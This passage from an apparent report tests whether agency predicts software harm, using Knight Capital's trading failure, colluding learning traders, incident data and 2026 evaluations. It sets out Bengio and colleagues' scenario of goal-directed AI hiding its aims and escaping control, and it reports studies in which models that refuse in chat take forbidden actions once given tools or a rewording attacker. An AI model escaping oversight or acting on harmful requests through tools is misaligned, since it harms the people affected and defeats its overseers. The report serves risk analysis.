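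On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working count. Suppose a customer ordered 1,000 shares and the server sent one child order for 100 shares every second. With the count, the server would stop after ten seconds, but without it, the server would send 2,700 child orders in 45 minutes and buy 270,000 shares. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information.

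In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight's orders also moved the market, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

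Several people at Knight could have stopped the faulty trading earlier. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the messages weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. After trading began, technicians left the system running while they looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too, and the losses grew faster.

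Knight also lacked simple checks that would have limited the damage. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight's monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, and Knight fixed that system without checking whether others had similar weaknesses.

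Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. In its order, the SEC blamed the missing controls and warned that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### Scoring the sell program and the router

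In the table, the boundary around the sell program includes its rule and the volume data it received, but not the funds or any other trader. For Knight, the boundary includes SMARS on its eight servers, but not the rest of Knight's software, its staff or the exchanges. The last column describes the router while it was running Power Peg.

| Property | Sell program, 2010 | Knight's router as designed | Knight's router on 1 August 2012 |
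|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Social ability | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Reactivity | Both readings | Both readings | Liberal reading only, to new orders |
| Pro-activeness | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Running over time | Both readings, until the order is complete | Both readings | Both readings |
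| Own agenda | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading, strict reading disputable | Liberal reading only |
| Effect on later input | Both readings | Both readings | Liberal reading only, at a stretch |

The sell program scores the same as the thermostat. It meets the Franklin-Graesser definition and, on a liberal reading, the weak notion of agency. The two systems differ in the direction of their feedback, which none of the seven properties covers. A system meets the last property whether its effect on its later input slows the system down or speeds it up. The exchange's five-second pause also scores the same, since it too was a fixed rule that monitored the market, acted on it, and changed what happened next. Yet the pause helped to stop the fall in price that the sell program had helped to cause.

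Knight's router is harder to classify because its failure changed how well it met the criteria for agency. As designed, it responded to each completed trade, so it met the Franklin-Graesser definition as easily as a thermostat does. On 1 August, the trades no longer affected what the faulty code did next. On a loose reading, they could still be said to affect it indirectly, since the losses led technicians to change the servers, and that change sent more orders through Power Peg. On any stricter reading, the router stopped being an agent when it lost this feedback, as MCAS did when its sensor lost its vane, and that loss made the router dangerous.

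This is at best a weak counterexample to the necessity claim (N). A regulator who had used the Franklin-Graesser definition to screen Knight's systems in July 2012 would have classified the router as an agent and listed it for review. The router failed the definition only during the 45 minutes in which it was doing damage, when screening would have been no use. The sell program is no better as a counterexample, because it was an agent before, during and after the crash. Only a strict reading of the weak notion of agency excludes both systems.

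Trading systems are therefore the weakest counterexample to N among the cases so far. Phoenix and Horizon failed even the liberal test of autonomy, and X's feed algorithm is not an agent if we look at a single ranking request. Trading programs, by contrast, sense a market and act on it in a loop, without a person at each step, and their dangers come largely from that loop. Payroll and accounting software is a better main example for showing that dangerous software need not be an agent.

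### Programs that learn to trade

The sell program and Knight's router followed rules that people had written. Newer programs work out their own rules, which makes them agents on stricter readings too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey from September 2026, describes a move from automating the execution of human decisions to automating the decisions themselves, at first with reinforcement learning and now also with agents that use language models. Its main concern is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep their profits high without making an agreement.

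In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) first modeled speculators who have private information about an asset's value. Such traders have a reason to be cautious, since a large order reveals what they know and moves the price against them. Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent" by reacting too little to their information, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

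They found two ways this can happen, and the first depends on punishment. In an invented example, two programs both have information that a share trading at $100 is really worth $112, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. The table gives the profit on one day's trading.

| What the programs buy | Price | Profit of program A | Profit of program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
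| 3,000 each | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| A buys 4,500, B buys 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If the programs compete, each buys 4,000 shares, because neither can then do better by changing its own order. Both would earn more by buying 3,000, but each could then gain another $2,250 by buying 4,500 instead. Suppose B has learned to buy 3,000 as long as the price ends at $106, and to switch to 4,000 for the next week if it ends higher. The day after A buys 4,500, both go back to earning $16,000 a day, which is $2,000 less than A would earn by cooperating. After two days of this A is worse off, so a program that has learned from enough such episodes will stick to 3,000. The two programs never exchange messages, because they can get all the information they need from the price. Everyone else in the market faces a less accurate price, $106 instead of $108 for a share worth $112.

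This works only if the price reveals what the other program did. If random orders from other people often pushed the price to $107.50, B would punish A for something A hadn't done, and cooperation would break down. This fits the finding by Dou and colleagues that this kind of collusion occurs when there is little risk from random trading and many investors pay little attention to information.

In other conditions the programs reach a similar result through a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias". A program that learns by trial and error tries large and small orders and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each size is. If a large order coincides with an unlucky price move, the estimate for large orders falls and the program stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the mistake. The opposite error doesn't last, because a program that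 overrates large orders keeps placing them, and the results soon correct its estimate. Over time the programs drift towards small orders, and if they all have the same bias, they all make high profits. The 2026 survey calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets, whereas collusion by punishment does not.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of its variants in the paper and pointed out that colluding means having a secret agreement, which the paper denies in its first lines. His objection is reasonable when the question is blame, particularly in the second case, where the programs make high profits by mistake. But other investors get the same inaccurate prices whatever the behaviour is called. The word matters more to lawyers, because the paper warns, in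 a passage quoted by the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that programs can do this without the explicit coordination that breaks antitrust law.

A more serious limit is that the evidence comes from simulations. Real markets have many more traders, and firms can see a program's results and change it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern in a different setting in 2020, when simple learning programs that set prices for competing sellers reached high prices and kept them there by punishing any program that undercut the others. Two simulations with similar results make the mechanism more credible, but they don't show how often it operates in real trading.

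The survey also raises a worry that doesn't depend on collusion. Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. But programs that learned from similar data, or that run on the same model, may make the same mistakes at the same time. If 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by $5, half too high and half too low, their average estimate is right, but if all 100 use one model that is $5 too low, the average is also $5 too low. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, the programs were quite different from each other, and the trouble came from how they interacted.

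Learning traders come closer to meeting the strict readings than the sell program does. Their own experience shapes what they do, they choose among several ways to make a profit, they respond to the market as it changes, and each trade affects the next price they receive. They arguably take the initiative, since they try trades that nobody told them to make. It is less clear that they have social ability. The programs in the punishment case cooperate with rivals that have their own goals, but the weak notion of agency also requires a communication language, which these programs lack. A strict reader could therefore deny that they are agents because they collude without communicating, and the lack of communication also makes the collusion hard for regulators to prove.

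## What the criteria measure and what decides harm

### The cases side by side

The table below gives the verdicts on fourteen systems, each with the same boundary as in its earlier discussion. The second column shows whether each system meets the definition as Franklin and Graesser applied it to payroll software. "Arguably" means that a system meets it only on a generous reading of one clause.

| System | Franklin-Graesser definition | Weak notion, strict reading | Weak notion, liberal reading | Harm done |
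|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | None beyond discomfort |
| xbiff | Arguably | No | Yes | None known |
| Herbert | Yes | No | Yes, at a stretch | None known |
| Maxims | Yes | Yes, if it consults other agents | Yes | None known |
| BargainFinder and ShopBot | No | No | Yes | Slight load on stores' computers |
| MCAS | Yes, while its sensor works | No | Yes | Part in two crashes that killed 346 people |
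| Phoenix | No | No | No | Wrong pay for tens of thousands of people |
| Horizon | No | No | No | About 1,000 convictions, many hundreds of them wrongful |
| Robodebt's software | Doubtful | No | Yes | Over A$1.7 billion in unlawful claims |
| One-shot language model | No | No | No, if a call counts as one step | None proven, possible help with biological weapons |
| X's feed, as a live service | Arguably | No | Yes | Small shifts in political opinion, if these count as harm |
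| Sell program, 2010 | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed part in a crash that briefly erased about $1 trillion |
| Knight's router | Yes, as designed | No | Yes | Over $460 million lost in 45 minutes |

The sufficiency claim (S) and the necessity claim (N) are both false, whichever test we use. Under both the Franklin-Graesser definition and the liberal reading of the weak notion, the thermostat and Herbert are harmless agents, while Phoenix and Horizon are harmful non-agents. On the strict reading, the only agent among the fourteen systems in the table is Maxims, a harmless mail-sorting program, so a regulator who screened them with that reading would have missed every harmful system.

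The last column records harm done, which is only evidence of danger. Danger is expected harm, and a dangerous system can by chance do no harm for years. Horizon's record is enough to show that it was dangerous. Maxims has no recorded harm, but it was a prototype with few users, so the better reason to call it harmless is that it could change very little.

### How often agency and danger go together

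Hand-picked cases can refute S and N, but they can't show how often agency and danger go together. Of the eight systems that at least arguably meet the Franklin-Graesser definition, three did serious harm, as did three of the other six. These fractions reflect only the choice of cases. Adding ten thermostats would lower the first to 3 in 18, and adding ten trading failures instead would raise it to 13 in 18.

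A real estimate would require knowing how many agents and non-agents are in use, and how many of each did harm. Incident databases supply only the second number, and only for incidents that became public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself acted, and the table sorts these by how independently it did so.

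| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Records with real harm | Share | Adjusted share (all 487 records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 42% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 2 | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% | 45% |

The unadjusted shares exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm because the records for each level contain different kinds of events. For 76 of the 83 assistants, the event was a weakness that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, almost always before anyone was harmed. The same was true of only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous systems. Among real attacks and accidents, harm was common at both ends of the scale, occurring in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems. The adjusted column gives each level the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations,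 which removes most of the difference.

The adjustment is rough because some groups contain only one or two records, so it doesn't show that autonomy makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their data can't show whether autonomy has an effect. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry can't test N because it covers only generative AI and physical autonomous machines, so it would not have included Phoenix or Horizon. Other counts have similar limits. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares 695 incidents at low and high autonomy but draws no conclusions from the size of the groups, because the numbers reflect what people reported.

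Any count also depends on how its compiler defines an agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the AI Incident Database, counts a self-driving system or a patrolling robot as agentic, but not automatic emergency braking. Yet emergency braking senses the road, acts on the car and so changes what it senses next, which is enough to meet Franklin and Graesser's 1990s definition. MCAS closely resembles emergency braking, so it is a dangerous agent under their definition but would probably be a dangerous non-agent under the legal study's.

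Company records would not fill these gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies must file with the SEC. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of information or to democratic processes. If a feed harms society in these ways, the company running it is unlikely to have disclosed the risk.

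Data on everyday use are closer to what a regulator would need because they include uneventful cases. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 sampled tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through other software. Each type of action received average scores for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored only 2.9 for autonomy but 4.8 for risk.

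These are an AI system's estimates of risk. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were simulated, and it saw only its own customers' agents. Few types of action scored high on both scales, but that may be because people are reluctant to give agents risky work. In that case, the scores are weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

### What the definitions were for

The classic criteria of agency describe how a system is connected to its environment, namely whether it senses and acts, whether it keeps running, and whether its actions affect its later input. Each is a yes-or-no property, even when people disagree about how strictly to apply it. None of them concerns how large an effect the system can have, how well it does its task, or whether anyone should want the task done.

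The omission follows from what the definitions were for. Russell and Norvig offered theirs as a tool for analysing systems. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote for people who wanted to build agents, and divided their survey into theories of what agents are, designs for constructing them, and languages for programming them. In one of the imagined future scenes that open the survey, freak weather disables the air-traffic control systems of a country called Ruritania, and the systems of neighbouring countries use their social ability to prevent disaster, negotiating among themselves to guide its flights to safety.

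Franklin and Graesser wanted a vocabulary that researchers could use without ambiguity. When they considered whether a group of meeting-scheduling programs was one agent or several, they said the issue was what is "useful in communicating about agents". They suggested that researchers could sort agents by "the range and effectiveness of their actions", which is close to what a safety inspector would want to know. But they listed this as one option among others, such as the agents' senses, tasks and internal state, and it had no bearing on whether a system was an agent.

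Franklin and Graesser also came across a definition with something like a safety requirement. The researcher Lenny Foner held that an agent should be trustworthy and should degrade gracefully when it and its user misunderstand each other. Franklin and Graesser noted that Foner required far more than others did, and they settled on a much less restrictive definition.

The attributes closest to safety in Wooldridge and Jennings' survey are veracity and benevolence, which it lists among additional attributes that researchers sometimes discuss. Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask of it. Both assumptions describe agents in a theorist's model and simplify reasoning about them.

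Making these attributes compulsory would not have helped much. Horizon reported shortfalls that didn't exist, but it didn't do so knowingly, because it had no knowledge of the truth. Benevolence in this technical sense means obedience, and the sell program did exactly what its users asked. By the same definition, a model that gives a poisoner a working recipe is as benevolent as one that helps a pharmacist.

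Weld and Etzioni took nearly the opposite view of obedience. They called an agent "safe" only if it would refuse a direct order that would break a "dont-disturb" constraint. An order did take priority over a "restore" constraint. A benevolent file-cleaning agent might therefore have to give up some of its benevolence to be safe.

### Game players

A system can be a capable agent and still have almost nothing to damage, and the best examples are programs that play games. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed grading systems on four scales instead of asking whether they are agents. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, goal complexity is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Efficacy is its power to affect its environment, and depends partly on where it acts.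 A system that can only observe scores 0 for efficacy in any environment. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 if it can affect the outside world only through people, and 3 in the physical world. Each of the two higher levels of power adds one point.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, answering in a chat | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
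| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Go program AlphaGo learned from professional games and from playing against itself. During a match, it senses its opponent's moves, responds to them in pursuit of a win, and so shapes the position it faces next. This makes it an agent under the Franklin-Graesser definition. It plays better than any human, but it can only place stones. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi, which made it more general but no more able to harm anyone.

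A language model playing a Pokémon game is an even fuller agent. Software shows it the screen and lets it press the buttons. It has to explore, set itself smaller goals, and try another route when it gets stuck, and it may do this for days. It meets strict readings of most of the criteria, failing mainly on social ability, since the game's characters follow a script and can't negotiate. Apart from the cost of running the model, the worst outcome is a ruined saved game.

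AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score but differ by two points on efficacy, because AlphaGo acts inside a game and Claude can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a model's profile can change greatly with its tools and surroundings. If a developer connected the model that plays Pokémon to a company's email, its skill at exploring and persisting could have effects outside the game.

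Competence therefore adds to danger only when a system's effects reach beyond the game. A game player also has to stay confined to the game to remain harmless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping the environments meant to contain them. AlphaGo doesn't raise this concern because it can act only on the board.

### Properties that separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones

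If agency doesn't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, other properties should do better. The fairest way to test each property is to compare two systems that score similarly on the criteria for agency but differ in that property.

Reach is how much a system's outputs can change, and for how many people, without a further human decision. A thermostat has little reach, and MCAS had a lot. The harm such systems can do depends far more on what they are wired to than on the richness of their decision structures, which is how Wooldridge distinguished a thermostat from a fly-by-wire aircraft. But this definition of reach misses the harm Horizon did, because all its worst effects passed through people's decisions. The definition works better if a human decision counts as a barrier only when the person can check the output independently.

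Reach is also hard to grade. A thermostat would score 3 on the efficacy scale, above ChatGPT-3.5, because it acts on the physical world with limited powers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grading as a rough guide and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility to it.

Scale is the part of reach that covers how many people are affected. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents at Google in November 2024. Its chatbot, Gemini, told a student to die, and changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither a chatbot's reply nor a single search ranking does well on the criteria of agency, but the reply affected one person, while the search changes affected whole newsrooms and their readers. Scale alone is a poor guide to danger because it only multiplies the harm done to each person. A million copies of xbiff would still only change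 icons. MCAS killed fewer people than Phoenix mispaid in an average week, but that doesn't make it less dangerous.

The thermostat and the sell program differ in the sign of their feedback. The effect of feedback grows with time, so it depends on how quickly the fault is corrected. Suppose a faulty program loses $100 in its first minute. The table shows its total loss if each later minute's loss is half the one before (negative feedback), the same (no feedback), or one and a half times as large (positive feedback).

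| Someone stops the program after | Negative feedback | No feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $194 | $500 | $1,319 |
| 10 minutes | $200 | $1,000 | $11,333 |

The timing of an intervention hardly matters with negative feedback, but with positive feedback, stopping the program in half the time avoids 88% of the loss.

The sign of the feedback doesn't show whether a system is dangerous, because the sign describes a working loop, and the loops in MCAS and Knight's router had broken. Positive feedback can also be harmless. In Maxims, each time the user agreed with the program, its confidence rose and it became more likely to act.

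Speed matters only relative to the time people need to notice and stop an error. An automatic pause interrupted the market in 2010, but nothing automatic stopped Knight's router. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a cut-off after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

A slow system can also create problems faster than people can correct them. After Phoenix launched, its queue of pay requests grew by about 25,000 a month. But comparing speeds doesn't help with Horizon, because the Post Office denied that there was anything to correct. How fast people can correct a system depends on them as much as on the software, so it can change while the software stays the same.

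In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to over 40%. Over the same period, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. That works as long as a person can react before an action does damage, or someone can undo it.

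Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action. When the program Maxims files a message, for example, the action is usually easier to undo than when it deletes one. Weld and Etzioni observed that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people designed them to be, by adding an "uncompress" command or a dishwasher. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000 in a million, appeared to be irreversible.

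That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide to whether it does harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm. Many harmful acts are formally reversible. A court can quash a postmaster's conviction, for example, but it can't give back the months in prison.

When people consider what makes an agent harmful, they tend to think first of whether its aim is good or bad. Two of Franklin and Graesser's software agents, the file-compressing program Sumpy and a computer virus, differ in little else. Both keep running, act on the file system and change what they will find there later, but the computer's owner wants only Sumpy.

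Most of the harmful systems in the table had respectable aims, such as paying civil servants, balancing a branch's accounts, making an aircraft handle predictably, or selling a large holding at a sensible pace. An inspector who looked only for bad aims would have approved them. A bad aim also does little damage if the system has little reach. The type of action with the highest risk score in Anthropic's sample, 6.0, was planting hidden code to steal access keys for other software. Anthropic believes that many of these thefts were tests, in which case there were no real keys to steal.

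## Whether agency adds danger when capability is equal

None of the cases so far refutes the raising claim (R), that agency makes a system more dangerous if everything else is equal. Testing R requires pairs of systems that differ in agency and little else. Such pairs used to be rare, but developers can now run the same language model as a chatbot and with tools connected, and several teams compared the two setups in 2026. We first consider why one might expect R to be true, then turn to their results.

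### Three conditions for losing control

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the danger of advanced AI to the combination of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and use knowledge. Affordances are a system's means of acting on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is preferring some outcomes to others for long enough to pursue them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to estimate probabilities accurately is not, because its training rewards accuracy whichever answer is true.

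The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can write down a goal completely, so a training objective may leave out something people care about. Even if the objective is perfect, a system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources. A system with a goal therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, although nobody gave it that aim.
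3. A sufficiently intelligent system can work out how to do this, which may include hiding its aims until people are too weak to resist.
4. Affordances let it carry out the plan. It doesn't need a body, since access to the internet opens up a great deal, and even a system confined to one computer can influence the people who talk to it.
5. A system with a high degree of all three properties could therefore escape its operators' control, perhaps permanently.

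Without a goal, a system has no reason to avoid a shutdown. Without intelligence it can't find a plan, and without affordances it can't carry one out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that eliminating any one of these properties "would be sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". They propose a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how probable an answer is. It would have no goals and very few affordances, and they restrict both in case one restriction fails.

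They give no formula, but their claim behaves like a product. Suppose we could score each property from 0 to 1:

risk of losing control = intelligence × affordances × goal-directedness

A model that only answers questions might score 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. If tools raise its affordances from 0.1 to 0.6, the product rises to 0.24, six times as high. A thermostat has a fixed aim but no intelligence, so its product is zero no matter how many boilers it controls. On this account, more agency adds danger only if the other factors are present.

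Step 2 is much more convincing for goals that extend far into the future, since a program whose whole goal is to sort one list gains nothing by surviving after it has finished. The later steps rest mainly on scenarios. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has proved these impossible, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when an outcome would be extremely severe and its probability is unknown. That is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't establish how likely a loss of control is.

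The argument does not cover Phoenix or Horizon, since neither program worked to prevent its own repair. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a system without agency can be dangerous in other ways. Someone could use a Scientist AI to design a weapon or write propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the system to block any answer too likely to cause harm.

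MCAS is a harder case because the crews of two aircraft lost control to a machine with no intelligence. But MCAS did not resist the pilots' attempts to stop it. It repeated one command, and the pilots ran out of time. The three conditions concern systems that work against the people trying to stop them. If "loss of control" covers every machine that people fail to stop in time, a false sensor reading and a powerful motor are enough to cause it.

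### How the three conditions differ from the classic criteria

| Condition | Nearest classic property | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | None | The classic criteria admit a thermostat |
| Affordances | Acting on the environment | Any action meets the classic criterion, while affordances vary with how much a system can do |
| Goal-directedness | Own agenda, pro-activeness, running over time | Franklin and Graesser accept any goal a designer builds in, while Bengio and colleagues want a preference that the system keeps track of |
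| No separate condition | Social ability | Communication counts only as one more means of acting |

The 2025 conditions are matters of degree, and two of them measure competence and the size of a system's effects, which the classic criteria leave out. An inspector could therefore accept the whole argument and still have no reason to use the weak notion of agency or the Franklin-Graesser definition to look for systems that might escape control.

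Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) also treat agency as a matter of degree, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* lists four characteristics that increase it. A system is more agentic when its operators specify less about how to reach a goal, when it affects the world more directly without a person in between, when it behaves more as though it were pursuing a measurable objective, and when it plans further ahead. In their example, someone writing a literature review with a search engine must choose the queries, read the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

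Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from error and autonomy, which people often confuse with it. A bug can also take a system out of its designers' control, but they focus on the harm a system can do while working properly, such as delayed effects on people its designers never considered. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but they call it autonomous rather than an agent because it affects only the product in front of it. The same robot would probably count as an agent under the Franklin-Graesser definition.

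Directness of impact is close to what this report calls reach. If the definition of agency includes reach, R is almost automatically true, because a system that acts without a human check will usually do more harm when it goes wrong. It remains open whether the other three characteristics add danger when reach is equal.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, defend R most directly. Their team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, holds that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the more risk people face. They describe five levels:

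| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what input |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

To support the claim, they collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted these by value, such as accuracy, safety and privacy, and considered how rising autonomy affects each one. For example, a model that makes mistakes in a chat will also make them when it chooses a tool. In a task with many steps the mistakes accumulate, as Phoenix's small error rates per paycheque do over a year, and there may be no person checking the steps in between.

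This is a plausible mechanism, but the ranking isn't based on measured harm. Mitchell and colleagues also found that autonomy can bring benefits. For example, a more autonomous agent might give a blind person more help navigating a busy staircase. Their levels also differ in several ways at once. A fully autonomous agent has more freedom than a router, but it also has far more powerful means of acting, because it can write and run any program. We can't tell from the ranking which of these differences makes it riskier.

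### Losing control without a single agent

Bengio and colleagues look for the danger inside one system, or several that collude, while two well-known essays place it in the interactions between systems. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 600 of them. One policy prevents 100 crimes, and victims still report 60% of the rest, so reports fall to 540. Another prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that only 500 victims report. A system that minimises reported crime will choose the second policy.

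In the first half of his essay, Christiano worries that companies and governments will correct each bad measure with another, and come to depend on systems that nobody understands well enough to steer. People would lose control gradually, without any machine trying to take it. The second half does rely on agency, since it describes trained systems that seek influence for themselves.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). An agent-agnostic process continues no matter which people or machines carry it out. In his main story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. The companies that automate their management outcompete the others, and boards can no longer follow what their companies are doing. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and eventually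 use up resources that people need to live. Replacing any one system would change little, because a competitor would take its place.

These stories do include agents. Critch's management software plans and pursues profit, so it would meet most of the classic criteria. But an inspector examining each company's system would find it doing roughly what its owners asked, with no sign that it was trying to escape. Someone could object that the whole economy is a single agent with a harmful goal, but that uses the same reasoning as counting the Canadian civil service as part of Phoenix.

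Another reply is that if every system served its owner faithfully, the owners could use those systems to agree on limits, as governments have agreed to limit some pollutants. Critch argues that competition hinders such agreements, because whoever slows down first loses business. Which view is right depends on how well people can coordinate, and we can't determine that by examining the software.

Both essays describe imagined futures, so they are evidence of what could happen but not of how likely it is. The crash of May 2010, which no program aimed to cause, is a small real example, though a remedy as simple as a five-second trading pause wouldn't work in the essays' scenarios. If Christiano and Critch are right, making each system less agentic would leave some of the danger in place. R could still be true, since it compares individual systems, but acting on it would do less to improve safety.

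### The same model with and without tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the 2026 comparisons mostly measure whether a model that refuses in a chat still refuses when it can act.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. As a chatbot, it refused 58% of them. It refused 3% of the same requests when the researchers added a description of its role as an agent, instructions for using tools and a list of the available tools.

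Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, divided the change into steps. They tested eight models on a published set of harmful tasks, varying only the instructions and the tools. The table gives the share of requests that four of the models refused.

| Model | Plain chat | Told to act as an agent, but given no tools | Given tools, but told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
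|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling models to behave like agents made little difference to how often they refused. Giving them tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions said to reply in words, and telling them to use the tools lowered refusals further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because another model judged the chat replies, while a program searched the output in the tool conditions for harmful calls. However, this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a drop from 94% to 10%.

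A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still take a forbidden action on the same request when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. For the requests that each model refused in chat, they counted how often the tool version led to a forbidden action. Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the chat requests, and 51.9% of those led to a forbidden action when it had tools. For the other four models, between 9.8% and 28.7% of the refused requests did.

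The model Command R had the lowest figure mostly because it rarely called tools. It called one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also named particular tools, so the paired requests had the same purpose but different wording.

Results for newer and larger models are more mixed. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, placed four of OpenAI's models inside five harnesses, the software that gives a scientific agent its instructions and tools. They sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, first as written and then through an automated attacker that rewords a request in response to the model's replies. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the harness led to a harmful answer, from the best of the five harnesses to the worst.

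| Model | Plain request | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 | −20 to +20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 | +36 to +58 |
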